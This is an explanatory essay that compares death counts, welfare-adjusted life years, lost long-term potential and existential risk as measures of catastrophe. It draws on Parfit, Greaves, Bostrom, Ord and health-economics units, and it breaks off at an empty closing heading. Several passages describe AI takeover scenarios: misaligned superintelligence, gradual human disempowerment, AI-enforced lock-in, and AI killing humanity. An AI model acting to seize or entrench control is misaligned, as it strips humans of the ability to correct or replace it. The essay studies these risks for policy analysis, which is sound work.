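# Common measures for comparing mass death, civilizational collapse and the loss of humanity's long-term potential

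## Four ways of measuring a catastrophe

A pandemic may kill millions of people and leave the world much as it was, a nuclear war might cause civilization to collapse for centuries, and some events could end humanity's future. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers who want to rank such disasters use four measures: the number of deaths, the years of good life lost, the share of humanity's long-term potential lost, and the probability of a catastrophe that destroys most of that potential. These measures often give different results, and sometimes they rank the same two disasters in opposite orders.

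The best-known illustration comes from the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons*, where the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, a prediction psychologists have since tested in experiments. But he held that the difference between 99% and 100% is "very much greater".

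His reason was the length of the future. He wrote that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history were a single day, 5,000 years of civilization would take up about four tenths of a second. The survivors of the 99% war might rebuild, and their descendants might live through the rest of that history, but the 100% war would leave no descendants. The difference between the two wars is therefore the deaths of the last 1% plus nearly all the history that civilization could have had.

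Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by their total happiness, would point to the vast amount of happiness that extinction prevents. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care instead about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. For them, the loss would be the highest achievements in these areas, which Parfit expected to come in future centuries.

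Counting deaths reverses the answer. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world's population at 8.2 billion in July 2026. A war that kills 99% of people would therefore cause about 8.12 billion deaths, and killing the remaining 1% would add another 82 million. By this measure, the difference between peace and the 99% war is 99 times as large as the difference between that war and extinction. It also makes killing the last survivors exactly as bad as a pandemic that kills 1% of today's population, because 82 million people die in each case. A death count doesn't reflect the fact that there are no more births after the last 82 million deaths.

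### What each measure records

- A death count records how many people a catastrophe kills, and leaves out how long they would have lived, how well the survivors live, and everyone who never comes to exist as a result.
- Welfare-adjusted life years record the years of life lost, with a weight for how good each year is, and in ordinary use they too leave out people who never come to exist.
- The fraction of potential lost records what share of the whole future's value an event removes, and on a long enough future it leaves the deaths of people now alive almost invisible.
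- Existential risk, meaning the probability of an existential catastrophe, records how likely humanity is to lose all or most of its long-term potential, and leaves out both the disasters it recovers from and any smaller loss that lasts.

Health economists have developed several versions of the welfare-adjusted life year. The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in poor health as a fraction of 1. The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, measures loss by adding the years lost to early death to a weighted count of the years spent in ill health. The WELLBY replaces health with people's ratings of their own life satisfaction. Unlike a death count, all three can register a disaster that makes people miserable without killing them.

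Long-term potential is the value that humanity and its successors could still realise over the whole future. Measuring fractions of it requires a unit. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) uses the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Such an extinction scores 1, and an event that removes half as much value scores 0.5. The extinction is painless so that the unit excludes the suffering of the dying. Greaves uses "humanity" broadly, and would see no catastrophe if *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into another species whose members lived equally good lives.

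The fraction of potential lost and existential risk are easy to confuse because both concern the far future, but one can rise while the other falls. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, gives an example in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate that risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and so make civilization 5% less valuable at all future times. Existential risk would fall by one percentage point, since a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe, but the expected loss of potential would rise from 1% to 5% because the loss is permanent.

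### Expected value, and whose welfare counts

That comparison already relies on expected value, which is an average weighted by probability. It is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A one-in-ten chance of extinction amounts to 820 million expected deaths, the same as a disaster that is certain to kill one person in ten. But its expected loss of potential is 0.1, whereas the certain disaster causes almost no loss if humanity recovers fully. Expected value makes it possible to compare a gamble with a certainty within one measure, but it does not reconcile the measures with each other.

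How good the future will be is also uncertain, so Greaves considers measuring the loss against the future's expected value, the average over all the ways things might go, weighted by their probability. An event can then destroy most of the potential by making good futures much less likely, even if they remain possible.

The choice of measure reflects a disagreement about whose welfare matters. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) distinguishes a person-affecting perspective, which considers the interests of existing people, from an impersonal perspective, which also counts all the future generations whose existence depends on what people do now. (Many versions of the person-affecting view also include people who will be born whatever anyone decides.) On a person-affecting view, the 100% war is worse than the 99% war chiefly because it kills the 82 million people who would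 otherwise have survived. An impersonal view also counts the loss of everyone who would have come after them.

Death counts and life years, as governments ordinarily use them, roughly suit the person-affecting view, and the two measures of potential roughly suit the impersonal one. Someone with impersonal views could still use life years by including those of future people. A person-affecting view can also count harms other than death, because people who live on under a tyranny are worse off for it. Greaves notes that it is unclear how bad extinction would be on such a view, but expects even those who doubt that extinction would be enormously bad to treat a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe.

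### Recovery, extinction and takeover

A recoverable catastrophe is one after which population and technology return. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and note that such an event is not existential if humanity ever recovers, even if recovery takes many millennia. They give two separate reasons to fear a nuclear war, a pandemic or an AI disaster: it could kill billions of people, and it could cause extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. The likelihoods of these outcomes can differ greatly. They use estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5% and the existential risk from nuclear war over the same period at about 1 in 1,000. By his figures, roughly one full-scale nuclear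 war in fifty would destroy humanity's long-term potential.

Extinction makes recovery impossible, but humanity may also fail to recover from a catastrophe that leaves survivors. Greaves describes a world in which war or disease leaves a small population at subsistence level and advanced civilization never re-emerges. Such a collapse may destroy most of humanity's long-term potential.

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes, whether or not they kill anyone. The final premise of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is that the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, though the paper grants that this can be questioned. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people, with goals they did not intend) that creates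 a future of almost no value but conserves human beings, much as people conserve giant pandas.

A loss of control can also begin without a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a gradual route in which people hand consequential decisions to AI systems and lose influence until they have no realistic means of taking it back. The loss is reversible as long as people can still replace the systems or revise the arrangement. Once they cannot, the paper counts it as permanent disempowerment, even if people remain alive and materially prosperous.

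An AI takeover might kill no one, which complicates published risk figures. Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10% over the next century. Shulman and Thornley use that 10% unadjusted in their estimate of the risk of global catastrophes, which they define as killing at least 5 billion people. But Ord's figure could include takeovers that kill no one, which would not meet that definition.

### Four cases scored

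The table below applies the measures to four cases, using a world population of 8.2 billion. The life-year figures use Bostrom's round estimate of 40 remaining years for the average person. He subtracts a median age of a little over 30 from a life expectancy of roughly 73. Every lost year counts in full, and hardship among survivors of the pandemic and the war is left out. Both disasters are assumed to end in complete recovery.

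| Case | Deaths | Welfare-adjusted life years lost by people now alive | Fraction of potential lost | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that kills 1% | 82 million | 3.3 billion | Close to 0 | No |
| War that kills 99%, then recovery | 8.12 billion | 325 billion | Close to 0 | No |
| Extinction | 8.2 billion | 328 billion | 1 | Yes |
| AI takeover that kills nobody | 0 | Depends on how people live under it | Possibly close to 1 | Yes, if most of the potential goes |

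The position of the 99% war changes most from one measure to another. It is almost as bad as extinction in deaths and life years, but close to the pandemic in lost potential. If rebuilding takes 10,000 years out of Parfit's billion, and every year of the future is worth the same, the delay removes one part in a hundred thousand of the future's value. This result depends heavily on the assumption of complete recovery, since a rebuilt world that stayed even slightly worse would lose far more.

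The takeover causes no deaths, so it ranks below the pandemic on that measure, but it may destroy nearly all long-term potential, depending on what the AI systems go on to do. Greaves allows that even AI without feelings of its own might replace humanity and then create great numbers of other beings with good lives, and that this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. The loss in life years is equally uncertain. If AI rule made everyone's remaining years half as good, the loss would be 164 billion welfare-adjusted life years, half the figure for extinction. If people stayed as well off as before, there would be no loss, and if the AI systems cured their diseases, they would gain.

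### Why AI makes a common scale urgent

For much ordinary disaster policy, the choice of measure affects priorities more than whether to act. Better laboratory safety, for instance, should save lives and make an extinction-level pandemic less likely, so it is beneficial on all four measures, though to very different degrees.

AI may improve some of these measures and worsen others. A 2020 research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examines how AI could lead to human extinction, but also observes that safe, powerful AI could automate many of the safeguards against other catastrophes. Bostrom writes that superintelligence might cure diseases, help governments avoid wars and counter new bioweapons, but would also bring dangers of its own, including catastrophic misalignment. He describes the choice as one between "different risky trajectories", because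 going without superintelligence would leave the risks from other technologies and the 170,000 deaths that already occur every day. At that rate, ordinary deaths match the toll of the 1% pandemic about every sixteen months.

Suppose a government could speed up AI development, and expected this to reduce deaths from disease, pandemics and war but raise the chance of a takeover that kills nobody. The benefits would appear as lives and life years saved, and the main harm as a rise in existential risk. To compare the two, someone has to decide how many avoided deaths would make up for one extra percentage point of existential risk.

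## Definitions of existential catastrophe and of lost potential

Judging how many deaths are as bad as one percentage point of existential risk requires knowing which events the percentage covers. Philosophers have proposed several definitions of existential catastrophe since 2002, and the same beliefs about the future can yield different percentages under each. Comparing the definitions shows what a given percentage includes, but an exchange rate between deaths and lost potential also depends on facts about the future and on moral judgements.

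### From extinction to expected value

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly each person would be affected. A recession is local and endurable, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Besides death, terminal outcomes include a life sentence in prison, which radically reduces the prisoner's chance of living the life he or she wanted. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

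Bostrom divides existential disasters into four kinds, of which only the "bang" is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, his word for a form of life with capacities far beyond ours. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arises but realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilization gradually and permanently loses what people value.

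In 2013 Bostrom changed the wording to premature extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" matters because, as Greaves points out, the laws of physics make humanity's eventual extinction inevitable even if everything goes well.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, tested these ideas on two imagined dictatorships. The first rules the Earth for thousands of years with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano kills everyone. If only extinction counted, the eruption would be the catastrophe, even though the regime had already done most of the damage. Bostrom's definition correctly identifies the takeover as the catastrophe. The second dictatorship leaves a slight chance of escape, so it is unclear whether its takeover meets Bostrom's definition. If the takeover counts and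 humanity later escapes, the loss will not have been permanent, which the definition requires it to be. If it doesn't count, the definition omits the kind of event that people concerned about existential risk want to prevent.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that potential comes in degrees. They defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. On their definition the second takeover is a catastrophe, and if the chance of escape later disappears, that is another one, because most of the remaining expected value goes with it. An escape would be an "existential eucatastrophe", an event after which the future's expected value is much higher than before. (They borrowed "eucatastrophe" from Tolkien, who used it for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.)

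Ord nevertheless returned to the language of potential in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, where an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves, whose paper *The Monist* published in 2024, considers three things "potential" might mean:

- It could be the value of the best future that remains possible. But a dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow leaves the best future possible, so on this reading it would destroy no potential.
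- It could be the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. But a permanent dictatorship is frightening precisely because nobody expects humanity to follow that course under it.
- It could be the expected value of the future, with no such condition attached.

Greaves accepts only the third, which makes losing potential and losing expected value the same thing.

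### Greaves's test

The test compares how much value an event would remove with how much painless extinction would remove. Let V be the value of how the world turns out, C the event being examined, and X the immediate and painless extinction of humanity.

1. Estimate the expected value of the world on present evidence, E(V).
2. Estimate what it would be if C happened, E_C(V). The difference between the two is what C removes.
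3. Estimate what it would be if X happened, E_X(V). The difference between this and E(V) is the value of humanity's future.
4. Choose a large fraction, α. The event is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)]

Suppose the expected value is 120 units now and would be 20 after painless extinction, because some good things in the universe don't depend on us. Humanity's future is then worth 100 units. A takeover that lowered expected value to 60 would remove 60% of that. It would be an existential catastrophe if α, the share that must be lost, were 50%, but not if α were 90%. Greaves mentions both figures as reasonable, and thinks it is appropriate to leave α vague because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague.

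The test uses differences in value, so the zero point of the scale doesn't matter. Adding 1,000 units to every outcome would leave the takeover's share at 0.6. An event that left the world worse than extinction would score above 1.

The test assumes that extinction would be very bad. If painless extinction removed no expected value, the right-hand side would be zero, and any event that lowered expected value at all would pass. Greaves accepts that the test picks out very bad events only if the assumption holds. People with person-affecting views may reject it. So may people who give so much priority to preventing suffering that they might not consider an early end to humanity bad, and people who think humans do more harm to other animals than their own lives are worth. Anyone who rejects the assumption would need a different benchmark.

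Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. She imagines a sadist who creates and tortures an astronomical number of people this century, after which everything returns to normal. With enough victims, the fall in expected value could match that of extinction, yet the rest of the future would be unharmed. A measure of total loss would have to include this case, but she would exclude it from the definition to keep attention on realistic dangers, nearly all of which lower the value of the whole future.

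### Judging the loss before or after

A loss can be judged by what people could expect when the event happened or by how things eventually turned out. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a dictatorship that would destroy all the future's value if it lasted, and a 20% chance that people would escape it and recover completely. By the first standard, the takeover is an existential catastrophe at an α of 50%, because it removes more than three quarters of the future's expected value, so existential risk is 10%. By the second, only a dictatorship that lasts counts, so existential risk is 8%. Two forecasters who agree about everything that might happen could therefore report different figures because they use different standards.

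Judging events afterwards also means that some odd ones count as catastrophes. Greaves describes a case in which helping someone across a road changes who is later born and, through an unforeseeable chain of events, leads to a permanent dictatorship a century later. The act counts as a catastrophe because it caused an enormous loss of value. She finds this a little strange but not obviously wrong, since nobody could have had a reason to prevent the act.

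Judging existential risk beforehand requires choosing which kind of probability to use. Bostrom (2002) used the best subjective estimate available at the time. Some people worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and by his standard it posed an existential risk even though physics made that outcome impossible. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which are those the evaluator's evidence supports.

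She tests that choice with a case called Secret lock-in. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance forms, and people reasonably hope to win within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows this. If the public later discovers the truth, then intuitively the catastrophe happened at the takeover, and the discovery only informed people of it.

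Whether the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe under this definition depends on how we interpret "if C happened". Suppose people put the chance of a lock-in at 10% before the discovery, and the future is worth 100 units if they can win and nothing if they can't, so its expected value is 90. One way to calculate the discovery's effect is conditioning, which updates the probabilities as if people had just learned that the discovery occurred. The chance of a lock-in then rises to nearly 100%, the expected value falls to almost nothing, and the discovery qualifies as an existential catastrophe.

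Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which means considering what would follow if the discovery took place while everything before it stayed the same. Finding evidence of a lock-in doesn't cause one, so its probability stays at 10%. In the other 90% of cases, people find misleading evidence. Expected value remains 90, so the discovery isn't a catastrophe.

This choice probably has little effect on policy. Greaves observes that calling the discovery a catastrophe wouldn't misdirect resources, because people could hardly reduce their chance of learning bad news without also reducing their chance of learning good news. The choice would matter more to someone adding up separate catastrophes, who might count both the takeover and its discovery.

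Evidential probabilities also cause a problem for past catastrophes. If everyone has known since 2010 about a permanent dictatorship, its effects are already part of the evidence in 2023, so there is no further loss by this test. Greaves suggests judging such an event by the evidence people had before it happened.

### Successors of humanity

Greaves gives two reasons why human extinction would be a greater loss than the extinction of other species. Humans have an especially high capacity for well-being, and their intelligence has allowed them to increase their numbers, raise their living standards and perhaps one day settle space. Genetically altered descendants could also have both qualities, as could AI systems if they were sentient. If extinction is to be the test, she would therefore define it as the premature end of Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient. Such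 life would not have ended if our descendants survived on another planet, but if it did end, an unrelated alien civilization wouldn't make up for the loss.

Ord also takes a broad view of "humanity". In a passage quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, an essay on his definitions, he writes that he does not mean the word to exclude the value of other animals or the environment.

Deaths and lost potential can be completely separate. If AI systems killed everyone and then built a flourishing society of sentient AIs, 8.2 billion people would die, but possibly no potential would be lost. If the AIs had no experiences and created no beings that did, the death toll would be the same, but nearly all the potential would be gone. Which of these would happen depends on whether AI systems can be sentient and on what they would do with the world, and a definition of existential catastrophe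 can't settle either question. Many people would also reject outright the idea that no potential is lost in the first case. They could do so consistently on a person-affecting view, because the AIs' happiness does nothing for the people they killed.

### What a probability hides

Turning potential into a probability of existential catastrophe requires a cut-off, α, which discards much of the information. Suppose α is 50% and a government can adopt only one of two policies. Policy A cuts the chance of losing all of humanity's potential by one percentage point, and Policy B cuts the chance of losing 30% of it by ten percentage points. The 30% loss might come from a permanently unjust world order, or from lasting damage after a catastrophe that humanity survives.

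| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in existential risk, α = 50% | 1 point | 0 | A |
| Cut in existential risk, α = 25% | 1 point | 10 points | B |
| Expected potential saved | 1% | 3% | B |

Policy B saves three times as much expected potential as Policy A (10% of 30% is 3%) but does not reduce existential risk, because a 30% loss falls below the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off, α, to 25% makes B the better policy but exaggerates its advantage. A 30% loss then counts as much as a total one, so B appears ten times as good as A instead of three. Another cut-off would create the same problem for losses of other sizes, because the probability of a loss above the cut-off counts all such losses equally and ignores smaller ones.

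The cut-off affects published risk estimates in the same way. Someone who sees a 2% chance of extinction and an 8% chance of a takeover that removes 70% of humanity's potential would report an existential risk of 10% if α is 50%, but 2% if α is 90%. The expected loss is 7.6% of humanity's potential in both cases.

*Beyond Existential Risk*, the Forethought essay, offers a way to keep the missing information. It divides the effect of an action into two parts:

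Total effect = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. x marks the action, and b marks a baseline in which the time or money is wasted. The first part is the action's existential impact, and the second is its trajectory impact, the change in how good a future without catastrophe would be. All of policy B's benefit lies in the second part. For the essay's authoritarian world government, the first part is a gain of 0.01 and the second a loss of 0.05, so the total effect is a loss of 0.04, though anyone who looked only at existential risk would approve the government.

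### Maxipok and the objection to it

Bostrom proposed a rule of that kind, called maxipok. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule favours policy A. Bostrom called maxipok at best a rule of thumb, and wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

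*Beyond Existential Risk* calls a strict version of this condition Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, nearly all the probability lies either on futures worth close to nothing or on futures of some very high value, and nothing people do can move the future out of these two groups. If Dichotomy held, losses of 30% would hardly ever occur, so policy B would prevent almost nothing. The essay examines three arguments for Dichotomy.

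One argument is that any reasonably good civilization might gradually approach the best possible one. The essay gives the counterexample of an immortal dictator who learns what is morally valuable but doesn't care, or who avoids moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

A second argument is that value might have an upper limit that most surviving civilizations would nearly reach. A peaceful world of a hundred billion happy people seems close to ideal by ordinary standards. But badness probably has no comparable limit, so futures could still differ greatly in how bad they are.

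Finally, the best uses of resources might be a thousand or more times as valuable as other likely uses, so that a civilization would either find them or achieve comparatively little. The essay takes no position on this, but argues that Dichotomy wouldn't follow even if it were true. If different groups controlled different parts of space and only some of them used their resources well, the total value could fall anywhere between nothing and the maximum.

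Several readers defended maxipok in comments on *Against Maxipok*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the essay. One objected that a rule of thumb can't be false and should be judged by whether it guides decisions better than the alternatives. This reader also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that lead away from the best outcomes leave less than 10% of the value otherwise available. Such lock-ins would be existential catastrophes even with α at 90%, so following maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. Another reader thought that with a very large number of independent groups, good and bad territories would average out, leaving little to influence except survival. A third made the practical argument that rival governments might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values should last.

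The practical case seems the strongest of these, because it holds even if many futures are of middling value. The weaker Dichotomy would preserve more of the original rule, but the reader offered it as an intuition, and there is no data, in *Beyond Existential Risk* or elsewhere, on how much value different lock-ins would leave. The paper judges that a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, partly because AI systems could copy themselves exactly and enforce a constitution indefinitely. If that is wrong and lesser losses fade with time, policy B's 30% loss would shrink towards zero.

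Forethought's *Better Futures* series takes the objection further. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that humanity could avoid catastrophe and still fall far short of what is possible. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) separates Surviving, the probability of avoiding a near-zero-value future this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid one. It argues that we are closer to the ceiling on Surviving, so there is more room to improve Flourishing.

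If Surviving is 90% and Flourishing is 20% of the best feasible future, the expected value is 18% of the best. Removing every existential risk would raise it to 20%, while raising Flourishing to 30% would bring it to 27% with the risk unchanged. This comparison doesn't show that anyone knows how to raise Flourishing. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill calls doubts about tractability "the strongest argument against the better futures perspective".

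The series also changes the benchmark. Greaves measures a loss against the future's expected value, so in this example extinction scores 1, and the 82% by which the future falls short of the best isn't a loss, because no event removed it. Measured against the best feasible future, extinction is a loss of only 18%, and the 82% shortfall is by far the larger problem. Cotton-Barratt and Ord noticed a similar ambiguity in Bostrom's definition. They read it as a comparison with the most optimistic potential, which would make merely failing to achieve a eucatastrophe a catastrophe.

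Scoring a future against the best possible one can also mislead. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one of the series' authors warned that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best sounds barren, but our own world with all the harm and pain removed might score that low.

### The charge of hidden moral assumptions

Cremer and Kemp, two critics within the study of existential risk, argue in *Democratising Risk* that abstract and ambiguous definitions often hide moral and empirical assumptions. They write that these assumptions can distort which risks researchers prioritise and which policies they recommend. They also argue that the dominant approach, which they call techno-utopian, does not represent wider human preferences.

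Critics can point to Bostrom's 2002 paper, which classes as a "crunch", and so an existential disaster, a world in which people live well for millions of years but never become posthuman, though many people might be content with it. The paper states one of its assumptions, that being alive is not worse than not existing. It also describes wars and plagues, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so demotes historical mass violence to a lesser class. Bostrom had written that calling a risk endurable doesn't make it acceptable or unserious. That answers the charge of indifference, but a rule such as maxipok would still rank preventing those disasters below preventing existential ones.

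Some longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, have a related complaint. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues that the movement's vocabulary has locked in what began as rough heuristics and now discourages people from calculating expected value. The choice between policies A and B shows how that can happen.

Greaves defends definitions that contain value judgements, though she doesn't discuss Cremer and Kemp. She argues that people talk about existential catastrophes because they would be so bad, and that a purely descriptive definition limited to extinction would leave out permanent dictatorship. A descriptive definition also wouldn't remove moral disagreement, because people who agreed on which events were existential catastrophes would still disagree about how bad they were. When a simpler term is enough, Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend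 "extinction risk", which everyone understands.

The charge is weaker against Greaves's formula than against Bostrom's original wording, because the formula shows that moral assumptions enter through V, α and the choice of extinction as the benchmark. Readers can't see these assumptions when someone publishes only a probability. A total utilitarian and someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering could both report a 10% existential risk but mean quite different events.

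The two sides' recommendations are closer than they first appear. Cremer and Kemp want to separate the study of catastrophe and extinction from the ethics of human existence. Greaves suggests using the value-laden concept to decide which events deserve attention, then studying those events, such as AI lock-ins, in less value-laden terms. Cremer and Kemp also call for deliberative democratic processes, which bears on who should choose V and α. Greaves leaves that choice to whoever uses the formula.

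## Evidence from health economics on deaths and life years

Governments need values for lives and for quality of life, and they usually base them on data from the public. Health economists ask people how they would trade length of life against health, collect ratings of life satisfaction, and observe how much more pay workers want for dangerous jobs. Officials use the results to convert between deaths, illness and money when they compare hospital treatments or road barriers. A few economists have tried to apply the same values to disasters that could kill hundreds of millions of people.

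### How economists build the units

The World Bank and the World Health Organization introduced the disability-adjusted life year (DALY) in a 1993 study of the global burden of disease. It adds years of life lost to years lived with disability. According to *Global, Regional, and National Disability-adjusted Life-years*, each death adds the remaining years that a reference life table gives for someone of that age. For illness, researchers multiply the number of people who have a condition by a weight for its severity, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. If 1,000 people live for a year with a condition weighted 0.2, the total is 200 DALYs. Five deaths would also add 200 DALYs if each person had 40 years left. The original version also discounted future years and gave extra weight to young adulthood, but later versions dropped both adjustments.

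The QALY's weights usually come from surveys. In a time trade-off, people choose between, say, ten years with a condition and fewer years in full health. Someone who finds eight healthy years just as good gives the condition a weight of 0.8. In a standard gamble, they choose between living with the condition and taking a treatment that would either cure or kill them. If they would accept the treatment only when its chance of success was at least 90%, the weight is 0.9. In a simpler method, they mark the condition on a line between the worst and best health they can imagine. The methods can give different weights, partly because answers to the gamble also reflect how much people dislike risk. Some people rate the most severe states as worse than death, which gives those states negative weights.

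QALYs and DALYs cover health and nothing else. A healthy person living under a permanent dictatorship still gets a full QALY every year.

The WELLBY is a broader measure, based on surveys that ask people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. One WELLBY is a one-point change for one person for one year. What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* (2020) describes adding these up with equal weight for every person and every point on the scale, so raising ten people from 7 to 8 counts the same as raising one person from 0 to 10. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* gives an invented example of two programmes for patients in deprived areas. One costs £2,000 per person and raises average satisfaction over the year by 0.63 points, or about £3,200 per WELLBY. The other costs £550 per person and raises it by 0.55 points, or £1,000 per WELLBY.

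HM Treasury's background paper on methods and approaches also recommends a monetary value for the WELLBY, with a central figure of £13,000. The lower end of the range is based on the official value of a QALY, and the upper end on research into what people would pay for more satisfaction. WELLBYs and QALYs include some of the same benefits, so adding them together can count a benefit twice. The WELLBY also works poorly for children, and Isaac Parkes, a researcher at the London School of Economics, has proposed a separate version for them.

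To measure deaths in WELLBYs, we must also decide which life satisfaction score is as bad as being dead. Suppose everyone alive rates their life at 6 and an AI takeover permanently lowers this to 3. If death is equivalent to a score of 0, people now alive lose half as much wellbeing from the takeover as they would from extinction. If death is equivalent to 2, they lose three quarters as much. We can't determine which score is right from satisfaction ratings alone.

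Economists calculate the value of a statistical life from the money people accept or pay for small changes in their risk of death. If 10,000 workers each require an extra $1,000 a year to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, on average one of them will die, and the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists estimate these trade-offs from wages, purchases such as smoke alarms and bike helmets, and surveys. Shulman and Thornley note that US agencies rely mainly on wages and European ones on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the current figure at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012.

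Estimates of the value of a statistical life vary widely. Martin and Pindyck's *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020) reports a range of 3 to 10 times a person's lifetime income or consumption, and cites a study of American soldiers' re-enlistment decisions that found only $3–4 million. Estimates also depend on income. *The Benefits and Costs of Social Distancing in Rich and Poor Countries* (2020) points out that people in poor countries accept greater risks for less money, though perhaps because they have to.

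Agencies normally assign the same value to a life at every age, even though a child who dies loses far more years of life than a pensioner. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) tried to change this in 2024 by doubling the value for people under 18. It dropped the policy in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The CPSC's notice (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who saw "no sound rationale" for the approach.

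| Unit | Age | Quality of life | Adding across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALY | Earlier deaths cost more years | Health only | A healthy year counts the same for everyone |
| QALY | Younger people usually have more years to gain | Health only | A QALY counts the same for everyone |
| WELLBY | Longer lives add more points, with no established version for children | Overall life satisfaction | A point counts the same for everyone, at every level |
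| Value of a statistical life | Usually one value for all ages | Ignored, except through what people will pay | Payments add up, and richer people can pay more |

### The units at catastrophic scale

Counting life years distinguishes between disasters that a death count or a single value per life would treat as equal. Suppose a catastrophe kills 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity. If each would have lived another 40 years, the loss is 32 billion life years. If the victims were mostly old and had 10 years left, the loss is 8 billion.

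Putting a monetary value on the deaths is harder. At $10 million a life, the total is $8,000 trillion, about 63 times the world output of $126.3 trillion that the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects for 2026.

Part of the problem is that $10 million is an American figure. World output per person is about $15,400, compared with roughly $85,000 in the United States. Reducing the value of a life in proportion lowers it to about $1.8 million and the total cost to $1,450 trillion, which is still more than 11 times yearly world output. Adjusting for income this way also makes an American's death count for more than five times as much as that of a person with the world average income. DALYs and QALYs avoid this because they don't depend on the victims' incomes.

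The other problem is that economists measure the value of a statistical life from risks of around 1 in 10,000, while the average person's risk in this catastrophe is about 1 in 10. *The Benefits and Costs of Social Distancing* raised the same doubt about Covid-19, when social distancing in Bangladesh was expected to reduce the average risk of death by 1 in 1,000. Most people who pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death couldn't pay $10 million to avoid certain death.

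Martin and Pindyck report that Hugonnier and colleagues used American data on health and insurance spending to estimate both the value of a statistical life and the amount the same people would pay to avoid certain death. The first was about $8.4 million and the second was $447,000. For 800 million deaths, the first figure gives a total of $6,720 trillion and the second about $358 trillion, a nineteenfold difference.

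Researchers have nevertheless multiplied the price of one life by the whole population. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), about legal attempts to stop a particle collider that some people feared would destroy the Earth, multiplied $5 million by six billion people to get $30 quadrillion. The American judge Richard Posner had argued that the amount people will pay to avoid a risk doesn't rise in proportion to it, and that they might ask nothing for accepting a minuscule one. The paper rejected his adjustment on the grounds that a life is worth the same however likely it is to end. That is reasonable as a claim about moral worth, but the $5 million came from economists' studies of what people will pay, which does depend on the size of the risk.

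A related paper, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, assumes that many deaths together are at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths. Given today's population, a 1-in-50-million chance of killing everyone would then be at least as bad as killing 164 people for certain. On this view, $8,000 trillion could understate how bad the catastrophe is, even though nobody could pay that much.

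### Deaths as lost consumption

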